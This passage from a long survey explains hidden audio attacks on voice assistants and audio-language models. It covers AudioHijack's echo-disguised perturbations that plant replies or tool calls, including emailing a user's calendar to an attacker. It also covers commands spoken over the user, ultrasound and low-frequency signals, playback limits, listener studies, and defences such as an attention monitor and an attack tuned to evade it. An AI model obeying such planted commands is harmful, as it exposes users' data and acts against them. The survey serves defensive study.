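Chen and colleagues call their method AudioHijack. The attacker chooses some text and searches for a perturbation of the recording that makes the model produce that text in its reply. The text may be a sentence or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something, such as search the web or send an email. Because the model builds each reply on what it has already written, it tends to continue in line with the planted text. An attacker could instead mix a spoken order into the recording, but people would hear it, and some models don't follow spoken orders.

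The search uses gradient descent, which runs into trouble with models that turn sound into tokens. A small change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the program can't tell whether the change helped. AudioHijack therefore calculates the direction of each step as though the model used a weighted mixture of entries. Suppose a slice of sound lies at a distance of 1.0 from entry A and 1.2 from entry B. The model picks A, but a simple mixture gives A a weight of 55% and B 45%. If a change moves the distances to 1.05 and 1.15, the model still picks A, while the weights shift to about 52% and 48%. The program now has evidence that it is moving towards B. (AudioHijack also adds random noise to the weights, which this example leaves out.)

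To cope with unknown requests, the program tries the same recording with many different ones and looks for a change that works on average. It also steers the model's attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next. In failed attacks, most of the attention went to the user's words, so the program favours changes that draw more of it to the sound. The whole search minimises

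average of ℓ(r | x′, q) over many requests q + α‖x′ − x∗h‖ + β · max(κ − A, 0)

Here x′ is the altered recording, r is the reply the attacker wants, and ℓ is small when the model gives that reply a high probability. A is the attention the sound receives, and the last term penalises values of A below a floor κ. α and β weight the other two terms.

The middle term keeps the recording close to x∗h, which is the original recording x with an ordinary room echo added. In a room, a microphone picks up a sound together with delayed and mostly weaker copies of it from the walls. A list of numbers h describes the strength of the copy at each delay:

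(x∗h)[n] = h[0]x[n] + h[1]x[n−1] + h[2]x[n−2] + …

AudioHijack starts from an h measured in a real room and adjusts it separately for each short stretch of the recording.

An echo suits the attacker because it consists of the recording's own sound. It grows and fades with the recording, whereas added noise can stand out in the pauses. People also hear echoes in most indoor recordings, so they have no reason to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues decided against hiding the perturbation by masking because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden that way.

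By their measurements, the altered recordings had signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 to 30 dB, compared with 22 to 27 dB for the better of two methods that add a perturbation directly. But they compared the echo versions with an echoed original, so the ratio leaves out the echo. They also ran no listening test. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), which reproduces an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, calls the clips "undetectable by human ears". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that people might not notice the change, although they can certainly hear an echo.

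### Results on open models

The chosen replies covered six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a malicious link, adopting a persona such as a pirate, and misusing tools. For each chosen reply, the group altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests, then tested it on 100 others, some typed and some spoken.

The average success rates on these unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%. The tests of tool misuse covered only the three models that could use tools. Those models made an unwanted web search 96% of the time when the attacker planted a fully structured tool call. They read the user's calendar and emailed it to the attacker 79% of the time. The other five kinds of misbehaviour averaged between 84% and 94% across all 13 models, with other language models judging whether each reply counted.

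Two models resisted the attacks noticeably better than the rest in some tests. SpeechGPT misbehaved in only 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. It has 1,000 sound tokens, while the two other models of its type have more than 16,300 each, so the attacker has fewer ways to adjust the model's input. Voxtral-Mini sent the calendar in only 59% of trials, because it often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email.

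Recordings worked on new requests much more often when they were trained on many requests. On Voxtral-Mini, recordings trained on a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the misbehaviour. Training on many requests raised this to above 77% for every kind of misbehaviour, and steering the model's attention added another 1 to 14 percentage points.

Most videos last longer than 15 seconds, so the group also hid 15 seconds of altered audio in longer clips. They tested this only on the smallest model, Gemma-3n, and only tried to make it claim it could hear nothing. The success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%. The search took 32 minutes for the shortest clip and 107 minutes for the longest, on two graphics cards.

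### Microsoft's and Mistral's voice agents

AudioHijack is a white-box attack, so it needs the model's parameters, or weights. Chen and colleagues therefore made the clips on models that anyone can download and sent them to three related models that Microsoft and Mistral run as online services. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 clips that had already worked on their own computers. The table shows how many of these also worked on the services:

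| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The group attacked Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini with clips made on open versions of the same models. Attacks on Voxtral Small succeeded less often for nearly every kind of misbehaviour. It processes sound with the same component as Voxtral Mini but has a different, larger language model. An exact web address seems especially hard to transfer, presumably because one wrong character spoils it.

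These results provide little evidence about models whose weights are secret. Meng Chen, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that attacking closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is much harder. But Chen added that such models often contain open components, including the part that first processes the sound, and the team is investigating whether it can attack those.

All of the paper's tests supplied the sound as a file, without a loudspeaker or microphone. According to AI Nexus Daily, Chen says the team has since injected sound into a live voice chat, but the team has not published that work. Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who worked on an earlier attack of this kind, cautioned in the same article that compression and other processing could weaken the signal in practice.

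Microsoft replied that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools for adding further protection. Microsoft is right about the scope of the tests, since the researchers defined the available tools themselves and did not attack a finished product. But Microsoft's reply left the further protection to each developer, and the company did not dispute that the model followed the hidden instructions. Mistral did not reply before publication.

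### Defences against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues first tried to warn the model by adding examples of malicious instructions to its prompt, but for most kinds of misbehaviour this lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points. Next they had the model check whether its reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of normal replies. It caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing, since a refusal can look like a reasonable answer to the request.

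Trying to detect attacks by changing the sound slightly and looking for a change in the output didn't work well either. Many perturbations are fragile, so the output should change more for an attack recording than for a normal one. Hiding some of the sound tokens from the model partly separated the two. But when the group set the detector to make both kinds of error equally often, it still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of normal recordings. Filtering, resampling and similar distortions of the recording worked little better than guessing.

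The best detector monitored the model's internal attention. AudioHijack draws attention away from the user's words and towards the sound, which leaves a recognisable pattern. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. When the attack was adjusted to evade the detector by steering attention less strongly, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. This defence requires access to the model's internals, so Microsoft or Mistral could use it, but a developer who only sends requests to their services could not.

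### Talking over the user

In experiments from July 2026, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who plays a command while the user is speaking to an assistant. This is closer to the case of an overheard video, although the user has already woken the assistant. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights. The command is louder or more compressed than normal speech and opens with a phrase that resembles a system notice, so that the model will treat it as a new task.

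The group combined 200 pairs of ordinary and malicious instructions with ten ways of disguising speech, some taken from older attacks on voice assistants. They mixed the disguised commands with synthetic user speech and gave the resulting audio to 11 models with simulated tools, so no harmful action took place. On average, the models followed the attacker in 49% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite least often, at 27%. Flash-Lite isn't necessarily safer, since it was less reliable at following instructions in general. With no attack, it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro.

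The method of disguise mattered more than the model. The table gives the average success over all 11 models for six of the ten methods, with and without a defence that the group designed:

| Disguise | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, as in *DolphinAttack* | 82% | 34% |
| Short pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Faster speech | 42% | 20% |
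| Whisper | 6% | 1% |

The ultrasound figure needs some caution because such commands depend on a real microphone's non-linearity, and these trials used digitally mixed sound. The result presumably depends on how the group simulated the microphone.

The foreign-language result is more relevant to videos because it requires no special loudspeaker and no search, only a command in a language that the viewers don't know. They hear the voice clearly but don't understand it. A recogniser set to English would probably have produced nonsense, but a model trained on many languages can understand the command. In a small test through the air, with three models at distances of 2 to 5 metres, the method worked in 10 of 12 combinations.

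However, the attacks often stopped the models from doing what the user had asked. The models carried out 76% of users' requests on average without an attack, but only 25% with one. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast may well look at the screen to see what happened.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. The volunteers asked about the weather and a travel route while the group played hidden commands at unannounced times. The ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Pulses were easier to notice, and volunteers often heard a voice they didn't understand when the commands were in dialect. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared its owner's live location with the attacker by text message. The ultrasound came from a signal generator,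 an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, so these results don't show that a video could do the same. Ling and colleagues used near-ultrasound, which a soundtrack can carry, to get commercial models to answer up to 94% of requests meant to bypass their safety training.

The group's defence separates the recording into two tracks and checks whether they come from different speakers. It then transcribes the quieter track and blocks the request if that track contains a meaningful instruction. It raised false alarms for at most 1.5% of normal requests with background noise from a street, bus, station or park. The rate was 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. A living room with a talk show on television probably sounds more like the meeting than the park, so the defence would be least practical where a video might carry an attack. It may also fail if the attacker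 replays or clones the user's voice.

### Sound too low to hear

In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the other end of the frequency range. They added sound between 5 and 20 Hz to recordings and measured how well six audio-language models still understood them. The added sound contained no command, so it could only make the models fail, like the untargeted attacks on recognisers.

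The group built one low-frequency waveform with the help of an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, and used it unchanged on all six models, including closed ones from Google and OpenAI. The largest loss in the study was on a test of recognising emotions in speech, where the accuracy of StepAudio2 Mini fell from 75% to 8%. On questions about speech, sounds and music, the six models lost between 11 and 15 percentage points. Random audible noise lowered accuracy on those questions about as much, so the waveform's advantage there is that it is hard to hear.

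Listeners rated how audible the interference was on a scale from 1 to 7. The low-frequency version averaged 1.33 and the clean recordings 1.17, while every other kind of interference scored at least 3.75. People can still hear such low sounds if they are loud enough. The usual formula puts the threshold of hearing at about 83 dB for a 20 Hz tone. Ordinary loudspeakers and headphones are also weak at these frequencies, so some listeners may have received very little of the interference.

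The same weakness would limit an attack from a video, because a soundtrack can hold a 10 Hz tone but a laptop or television can hardly play it. Zhang and colleagues simulated what a microphone would receive and did not play the waveform through the air. They argue that a suitable source could deliver it, and cite a purpose-built device whose low-frequency sound was measurable 3.8 kilometres away. Viewers would have nothing like that device at home.

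Their defence checks for an unusual amount of low-frequency energy and prompts the user to repeat the request if it detects any. The model then receives both recordings and answers from what they have in common. Average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was free of interference, and by less when the interference continued. An unnecessary repeat usually changed the results by no more than 3 points, although Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the general questions dropped from 75% to 62%.

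## From the video file to the microphone

To reach a phone, a command in a video's soundtrack has to survive the platform's compression, the viewer's loudspeaker, the air in the room and the phone's microphone. Each stage damages some kinds of hidden command more than others. Many of the success rates in this field come from tests that skipped all these stages, because researchers gave the audio files directly to a recogniser.

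### Compression

Video platforms re-encode uploaded soundtracks, usually as AAC or Opus. Like MP3, both formats discard detail that louder sounds mask, and a masking attack hides its command in that detail. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) gives this as the reason to expect compression to help against adversarial perturbations.

In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) used Carlini and Wagner's method to make five altered versions of each of 100 speech clips, then gave them to DeepSpeech as files. DeepSpeech returned the attacker's sentence for 92.45% of the altered clips. It never did so after the clips were compressed to MP3 or to AMR, a format designed for speech.

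The perturbations in this test were quiet but not shaped so that the speech would mask them, so commands that rely strictly on masking should do no better. However, the attacks tested were not designed to survive compression. Das and colleagues left out attacks that were, because searching for them was extremely slow and often failed.

Compression removed the command but did not restore the original speech. After MP3 compression, DeepSpeech got 40% of the words wrong in the clean clips and 78% in the altered ones. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) reports a similar result for audio puzzles designed to defeat recognisers. Compressing the puzzles with MP3, AAC, Opus or the speech format Speex did little to help recognisers transcribe them. Enough of a perturbation apparently survives compression to confuse a recogniser, but compression spoils a hidden command much more easily because the command has to produce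 particular words.

Compression can also remove near-ultrasound, because people can barely hear it. By the usual formula, an 18 kHz tone is inaudible below about 105 dB. An encoder that combined this threshold with the 2018 masking attack's assumption that the loudest sound in a recording plays at 95 dB would discard everything at 18 kHz. Real encoders are less strict, but Opus stores nothing above 20 kHz, so it would remove the top of a signal like NUIT's, which can extend to 22 kHz. Even so, one of the NUIT group's recordings shows an iPhone obeying a command in a YouTube video, so enough of the signal can get through. Nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

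Compression should damage plainly audible commands the least, because the encoder has to keep audible sound. AudioHijack's echo-like changes may also survive. Chen and colleagues resampled, filtered and otherwise distorted their recordings to expose the attack, and concluded that these steps probably failed to remove the changes. They did not report a test with AAC or Opus. Such a test matters for audio-language models, because compression is the only one of these stages that the sound still goes through when a user downloads a video and gives the file to a model.

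### How loud 88 decibels is

The viewer, not the attacker, sets a video's volume. In the 2016 tests, however, Carlini and colleagues set the volume themselves, and their commands reached phones about three metres away at about 88 dB.

At 88 dB, the commands were 28 dB above ordinary conversation, which is usually around 60 dB. That difference is a factor of 25 in sound pressure. Listeners judge a sound to be about twice as loud for every 10 dB increase, so the commands would have seemed roughly seven times as loud as conversation. Workplace guidelines in the United States recommend no more than four hours a day at 88 dB. Few laptops could produce that level three metres away.

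A viewer might play a video at about 65 dB. A distorted command at that level could still work in a quiet room, because what matters most is the signal-to-noise ratio. The group's conference room measured about 53 dB before they added any noise, which would give a ratio of 12 dB. That is slightly worse than the 15 dB of their main comparison, in which the phones accepted 60% of the distorted commands. (With little background noise, they often accepted at least 80%.)

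The phones failed to identify speech at all when it was less than 5 dB louder than the background noise. In the quiet conference room, a command would therefore have to reach at least 58 dB at the phone, and an ordinary video could be that loud. Against the 73 dB of noise in the main comparison, it would have to reach at least 78 dB, and a video at that volume would be uncomfortable to talk over.

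The phones also stopped responding when the loudspeakers were more than 3.5 metres away. The loss of volume doesn't explain this, because moving from 3 to 3.5 metres in open space lowers the sound level by only 1.3 dB. If the volume setting stayed the same, the command was still well above the 5 dB limit. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the recogniser was designed to ignore distant sound. Echo may also have contributed, since it makes up more of the sound as the distance grows.

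### Three attempts by journalists

A Tom's Guide reporter played the 2016 clips from a laptop and failed to trigger an Android phone, although Google Now responded to the reporter's own voice. The laptop may have been too quiet, but if the reporter included the static-like clips made for Sphinx, a different speech recognizer, those would have failed at any volume.

Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) describes a more successful attempt. Two journalists played YouTube recordings of the clips from their laptops to an Android phone and an iPhone running the Google app. "OK Google" seemed to work better than the rest. "What is my current location" came out as anything from "rate my current location" to "Frank Ocean". The article suggests that playing the clips this way degraded the sound. The test was informal, with no count of trials, but it used the route the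 2016 headlines described, and some of the sound got through.

In January 2018, Hackaday tried Carlini and Wagner's newer clips on a Google Pixel phone in a noisy room. The phone recognised only the sentence that people hear. Hackaday blamed the noise, the poor sound reaching the phone and the use of clips made for a different recogniser. Any one of these could have caused the failure. Carlini and Wagner's own recordings had failed even on DeepSpeech, the recogniser they were made for, when played through a loudspeaker.

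### Why quiet perturbations drown first

As a phone moves away from a loudspeaker, a song and the perturbation hidden in it fade equally, but the background noise in the room doesn't fade. Suppose a soundtrack reaches the phone at 65 dB in a quiet conference room with 53 dB of background noise. If the perturbation is 31 dB weaker than the soundtrack, the average in Carlini and Wagner's tests on speech, it arrives at 34 dB, 19 dB below the noise. This comparison is rough because it ignores how the noise spreads across frequencies, but it shows how little margin an attacker has.

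Some recent perturbations are far quieter. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that speech-driven language models kept generating output until they reached a set limit. This worked on 84% to 87% of recordings for the two main models. The alterations changed the waveform by at most 0.0001. If the file's samples run from −1 to 1, as they usually do, that is 80 dB below the loudest sound it can hold. Even if that loudest sound reached a phone at 88 dB, the perturbation would arrive at about 8 dB. Such a recording can be used against a service that accepts uploaded audio, but it is unlikely to work when played across a living room.

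Ultrasonic commands depend even more on distance. When Liu and colleagues ran physical tests on audio-language models in 2026, distance weakened inaudible commands more than commands spoken quickly, in a foreign language or in a dialect.

To test the effect of direction, the group kept the loudspeaker half a metre from the device and moved it round from the front to the side, playing each combination 20 times. Average success over all ten disguises fell from 69% at the front to 28% at 90 degrees, although some combinations still worked about half the time from the side. High frequencies travel in a narrower beam than low ones, so near-ultrasound would probably weaken most. A television usually points at the viewer, and a phone on a side table may be well off to one side.

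### CommanderSong through loudspeakers, YouTube and radio

In 2018, Yuan and colleagues hid voice commands in songs. Their first versions, in which the added perturbation was at least 14 dB quieter than the song, typically failed when the group played them over the air through a loudspeaker. The group attributed this mainly to noise from the loudspeaker and distortion in the receiving device.

At first they tried to measure that noise. They played several songs in a very quiet room, recorded them and subtracted the originals. They then added the difference, n, to the song during the search:

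minimise ‖g(x + δ + n) − b‖₁

Apart from n, this is the formula the group used for files fed directly to Kaldi. A perturbation that works with n added should also work when real equipment adds similar noise. But the measured noise came from one loudspeaker and one microphone, so the resulting songs might work only with those. The group therefore replaced the measured noise with random noise up to a fixed strength, which isn't specific to any device and forces the search to find a more robust perturbation.

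The group played two commands in a meeting room, 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S that recorded the sound, and passed the recordings to Kaldi:

| Loudspeaker | Credit card payment | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| JBL portable speaker | 90% | 96% |
| Asus laptop | 82% | 60% |
| Senmate broadcast speaker | 72% | 70% |

These percentages may overstate the danger. In its tests with files, the paper defines the success rate as the share of words that Kaldi recognised, not the share of complete commands. If the same definition applies here, a score of 90% for the ten-word payment command could mean that one word was wrong every time. The commands also seem poorly hidden, because the songs were less than 2 dB stronger than the perturbations, which had about 70% of the songs' power.

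For the YouTube test, the group repeated a five-second clip containing the command "open the door" four times, turned it into a video and uploaded it. They then played the video from a desktop computer through a Bose loudspeaker to an LG phone running iFLYTEK Input, a dictation app. The app recognised the command from up to half a metre away. Of the early experiments, this came closest to the attack in the headlines, because a commercial recogniser picked up a command hidden in music after YouTube had compressed it. But the test used only one short command, the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed, and the phone transcribed the command without acting on it.

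The group also broadcast a song over FM with a small software-controlled transmitter. An ordinary radio played it to three phones, and iFLYTEK Input recognised "open the door" every time. A broadcast could reach many phones at once without anyone playing a video, though each phone would need to be near a radio.

### Planning for echo

Random noise makes a perturbation more robust to hiss and hum but not to a room's reflections, which can last much longer than the 10-millisecond steps in which a recogniser processes sound. A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. If it is 0.42 seconds, the reflections of one speech sound overlap with about forty of the steps that follow. Each part of the perturbation, computed for a particular step, then reaches the microphone mixed with reflections of parts meant for earlier steps.

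The 2016 attack on Sphinx dealt with this by playing the sound through the real loudspeaker during the search. Later researchers simulated the playback instead. Researchers call the list of numbers h, which AudioHijack uses to add an echo, a room's impulse response. With impulse responses from many rooms, an attacker can look for a perturbation that works on average over all of them:

minimise the average over h of ℓ(h∗(x + δ), t)

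As before, ℓ is the loss and t is the target text. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had used it to make a plastic turtle that software mistook for a rifle from nearly every angle. In 2019, Qin and colleagues also used simulated rooms but tested the results only in simulation.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied the method to DeepSpeech and tested it with real equipment. They averaged across 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded in real places. They confined the perturbation to 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, a range that playback distorted less, and added random noise.

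They hid three phrases in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song by Owl City, and played the clips about half a metre from a microphone. For every combination they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed correctly in ten plays out of ten, both from the loudspeaker and over FM radio. The table shows how much stronger the music was than the perturbation in those versions, and in quieter ones that worked at least half the time:

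| Phrase and music | Always worked | Worked at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello world", Bach | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| "Hello world", Owl City | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| "Open the door", Bach | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| "Open the door", Owl City | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| "OK Google", Bach | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| "OK Google", Owl City | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

The wake phrase was the hardest to hide. Its perturbation had to be about as strong as the music to get a perfect score with the Bach cello piece. The pop song worked better than the cello, probably because the command could reuse sounds from the singing.

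To see what each technique contributed, Yakura and Sakuma repeated the "hello world" test with some of them left out. When they left out either the frequency limit or the added noise, they found no version that worked. When they left out the recorded echoes, they found some that worked, but the perturbation had to be about 4 dB stronger than the music. Including the echoes therefore made the perturbation more than 13 dB quieter.

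The perfect scores depend on how the researchers chose which versions to report. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each in a quiet room, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest ones that worked. An attacker can't test a video in the viewer's room before posting it.

### Testing in other rooms

In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) tried to make perturbations that would work in rooms the attacker had never seen. They attacked Kaldi and simulated the rooms by computer. Each room was a box between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, with a random height, reverberation time and position for the loudspeaker and microphone. For up to 2,000 rounds, the program drew a new room and took ten steps of gradient descent in it. A ten-second clip took about 80 minutes to process.

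The researchers played the clips about three metres from a microphone in a laboratory where they could change the reverberation time. They tried two versions of the method. One simulated only the first 512 samples of each room's echo, and the other simulated 8,192, or about half a second at the usual sampling rate. The table shows how many of 20 altered speech clips produced the whole command, and the share of words that Kaldi got wrong:

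| Reverberation time | Short simulated echo | Long simulated echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 5 clips, 42% wrong | 2 clips, 33% wrong |
| 0.51 s | 1 clip, 69% wrong | 2 clips, 42% wrong |
| 0.65 s | no clips, 92% wrong | 2 clips, 69% wrong |

The longer simulation worked better in echoing rooms but needed a stronger perturbation and about four times the computation. Most clips failed in every condition. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker can make many clips and use the best one, but this works only if the attacker can tell in advance which clip is best.

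Masking, which kept the changes near or below the threshold of hearing, made the task harder. With it, only the long simulation produced any complete commands, two out of 20. The kind of soundtrack also mattered. With the short simulation, five speech clips worked, but only one music clip and no birdsong clips did. The same laboratory had recommended music and birdsong for hiding commands in files, but commands hidden in them may be the least likely to work when played across a room.

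The number of wrong words generally rose as the group moved the microphone from one metre to six. Beyond about two metres, it rose more slowly for masked clips and fell for unmasked ones. At that range, reflections probably made up most of the sound, so moving the microphone further away changed little.

The group also compared general clips with clips tailored to the laboratory. Kaldi got fewer words wrong in the general clips, and the group reported that these clearly did better. But the two methods tied on complete commands, with six successes out of 60 each across speech, music and birdsong.

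In three other rooms (a lecture room, a meeting room and an office), four of 60 clips worked when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone. With furniture or a wall in the way, one clip worked, in the office with the loudspeaker outside the open door. A hidden command can therefore reach a phone in the next room, but these results give an attacker little reason to rely on it.

### Playback tests from 2026

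Simulated rooms are still the standard method. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used more than 700 of them to attack Wav2Vec2, an open recogniser. The search also shifted the clip slightly in time at every step, because a recogniser won't slice sound from a microphone at the same points as sound from a file. The best clip worked in four out of ten plays from a portable speaker to a laptop. The success rate was one in ten without the time shifts and zero without the simulated rooms.

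Protopopov expected masking to weaken the command but found the opposite. No clip made without masking worked, although Wav2Vec2 got only 44% of the words wrong in the one that used all the other techniques. Masking may have helped by lengthening the search. The program tightened the masking only after the command had worked in every simulated room, then had to make it work in all of them again. The best clip took 11.5 hours, compared with one hour for that unmasked clip. People could still hear the perturbation as noise, and going further would have taken more computing than Protopopov could spare.

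When sound is played through the air, making a recogniser mishear speech is much easier than making it hear a chosen command. As with compression, altered speech still causes errors in conditions that would destroy a hidden command. In a test for *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, researchers played altered speech from a loudspeaker to smartphones and sent the recordings to a recogniser. It got 78% of the words wrong, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

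### The microphone and the software behind it

Phones and smart speakers process the microphone signal before passing it to the recogniser. Noise suppression is designed to keep speech and remove everything else, so it should most degrade commands that sound like noise. It might also remove parts of a perturbation under music, depending on whether it treats the music as noise.

There is little direct evidence because many experiments bypass this software. Yuan and colleagues used an iPhone only as a recorder in their tests on Kaldi, Yakura and Sakuma used a separate Sony microphone, and Protopopov used a laptop's microphone. Tests on complete products, such as the phones of 2016, include the processing, but they can't show whether the noise suppression or the recogniser caused a command to fail.

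Many phones and smart speakers have another safeguard when they play the video themselves. They subtract their own output from the microphone signal so that they can pick up a person's voice over music, which should also weaken an audible command in the soundtrack. A near-ultrasound command may not be weakened this way, because it turns into speech only inside the microphone and the device's output contains no matching speech to subtract. This may partly explain why 10 of the 17 devices in the NUIT tests obeyed commands from their own loudspeakers.

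## What listeners noticed and understood

A sound that reaches the phone's microphone usually reaches the viewer's ears too, and the owner can cancel a command only after noticing that something is wrong. Several research groups therefore played their clips to people, but they asked very different questions, which heavily affected the answers. For example, listeners may recognize speech without being able to write down the command, or hear only noise and still wonder where it comes from.

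### Writing down the commands of 2016

Carlini and colleagues recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The listeners, all adult US citizens, earned $1.80 for transcribing a set of clips and 20 cents more for each one they got right. They could replay a clip as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the recordings contained human speech, possibly altered by software, and asked for their best guess. The listeners therefore had a better chance of understanding the commands than a phone's owner, who would hear a command once and without warning.

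Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript had the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version the listener had heard. They would have accepted "activate airplane functionality" for "turn on airplane mode", because an owner who understood that much would know what the phone was about to do. The results for the black-box commands were:

| Command | Understood when spoken normally | Understood when distorted |
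|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 87% | 94% |

These percentages are based on fewer transcripts than the paper's main results suggest. For the distorted "OK Google", the main results give a total of 376 and an appendix gives 94, apparently because the main results count each transcript once for each of the four judges. On that basis, the "call 911" figures come from 81 normal and 65 distorted transcripts. The rise from 87% to 94% could therefore be chance, but even if it is, the distortion did not hide that command.

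The researchers had expected nobody to understand the clip, and they attribute their mistake to priming. But knowing the words should have made the clip sound clearer to them and led them to overestimate how easily others would understand it. Perhaps they did make out the words but thought this was only because they knew them in advance. They also suggest that Americans know the phrase so well that they need very little sound to recognise it.

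This one clip also raises the paper's overall figure. Listeners understood 41% of the distorted commands, but about 24% without "call 911".

To check their own judgement, the group compared the transcripts with the commands phoneme by phoneme. For the distorted "turn on airplane mode", 47% of transcripts matched at least half of the phonemes, about twice the share that got the meaning right. Many people who didn't understand the command had evidently heard a good part of it.

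The white-box noises, which the group computed from Sphinx's parameters, were much harder to understand. Only one of 377 transcripts kept the meaning of the command, compared with 74% of transcripts of normal speech. No listener got more than half of the words right, and three quarters of the transcripts had no word in common with the command. Listeners again did better when scored on phonemes, with 10% of the transcripts matching at least half of them.

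In a second test, the group played a spoken phrase, then a white-box command, then another spoken phrase. Listeners transcribed the spoken phrases with 80% accuracy, but only 24% tried to transcribe the command. The researchers concluded that most people believed the command was not speech. That is reasonable, but listeners may also leave a blank when they suspect there is a voice but can't make out any words.

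### Choosing between two answers

Lepori and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, thought transcription was too demanding a test, since someone who can't name what they heard may still pick it out of two options. For a paper released in 2020 and published in 2022, they made new clips with the white-box code, which Carlini had given them. They then ran five experiments in which listeners chose between two answers, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

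| Experiment | Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hear a clip forwards and backwards, and say which version contains English | 70.6% |
| 2 | Hear one clip, and say whether it is speech | 62.2% |
| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a well-known phrase | 67.6% |
| 4 | Do the same, but see the two words only after hearing the clip | 67.8% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

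The researchers registered their plans in advance. For each experiment, they recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, and an average of 77 per experiment passed the checks on attention and sound quality. All five scores were too far above 50% to be luck. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with clearer instructions, the score fell to 63.8%, still well above chance.

Playing a clip backwards keeps its length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so listeners in the first two experiments could identify the answer only from the patterns of speech. They could have done so without understanding a word. The third experiment required some understanding. Listeners heard, for example, "It is no use crying over spilled" and chose between "milk" and "medicine", though recognising one word such as "crying" would have been enough to choose correctly.

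That design may have been flawed, because a listener who saw the word "medicine" might think of "laughter is the best medicine", replay the clip and then hear it that way. The fourth experiment therefore held the options back until the clip had finished. On trials where people played the clip only once, and so had no hint while listening, they scored 69.8%. Those trials were probably easier, though, since people tend to replay what they haven't understood.

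The sums are the strongest evidence that listeners understood the words, because someone who mishears one word of "six minus two" will usually get the wrong answer. A listener who caught only "minus" could do a little better than chance by choosing the smaller number. The researchers therefore looked separately at the sums for which that choice is wrong, and people still got 67.8% of them right.

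A simple model helps to compare these scores with the transcription results. Suppose a listener knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. The score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2s − 1

For the sums, s is 0.646 and k is about 0.29, so people behaved as though they understood about three sums in ten. In the first experiment, k is about 0.41. These figures are rough because a listener can also partly know an answer, but both are far higher than one transcript in 377.

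These results may not apply directly to the noises of 2016. For the third and fourth experiments, the researchers used the 20 phrases that people had found easiest to recognise as speech. All the clips were designed to be fed to Sphinx as files, whereas a video would need clips adapted to a loudspeaker. The paper also describes the clips as synthetic speech with some features removed. If that description is accurate, they may have kept more of a voice than the noises made by the final method of 2016, which started from a written phrase with no voice at all.

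The listeners had also been told that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips, so they were listening for words, which gave them an advantage over any viewer. Even so, they labelled 38% of the reversed clips in the second experiment as speech. Somebody watching a kitten video isn't listening for a message and would probably take a burst of hiss for a fault in the sound, as most of the listeners in 2016 seem to have done.

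However, an owner doesn't need to transcribe a command, only to suspect one and look at the phone. Lepori and Firestone point out that real commands, like their sums, come from a small set of likely words, such as "call", "open" and the digits. An owner who has heard of these attacks is therefore in much the same position as the listeners in their study. The white-box noises are unintelligible to an unsuspecting person who hears them once, but that word is too strong for someone who expects a command.

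### Nonsense that sounds like a voice

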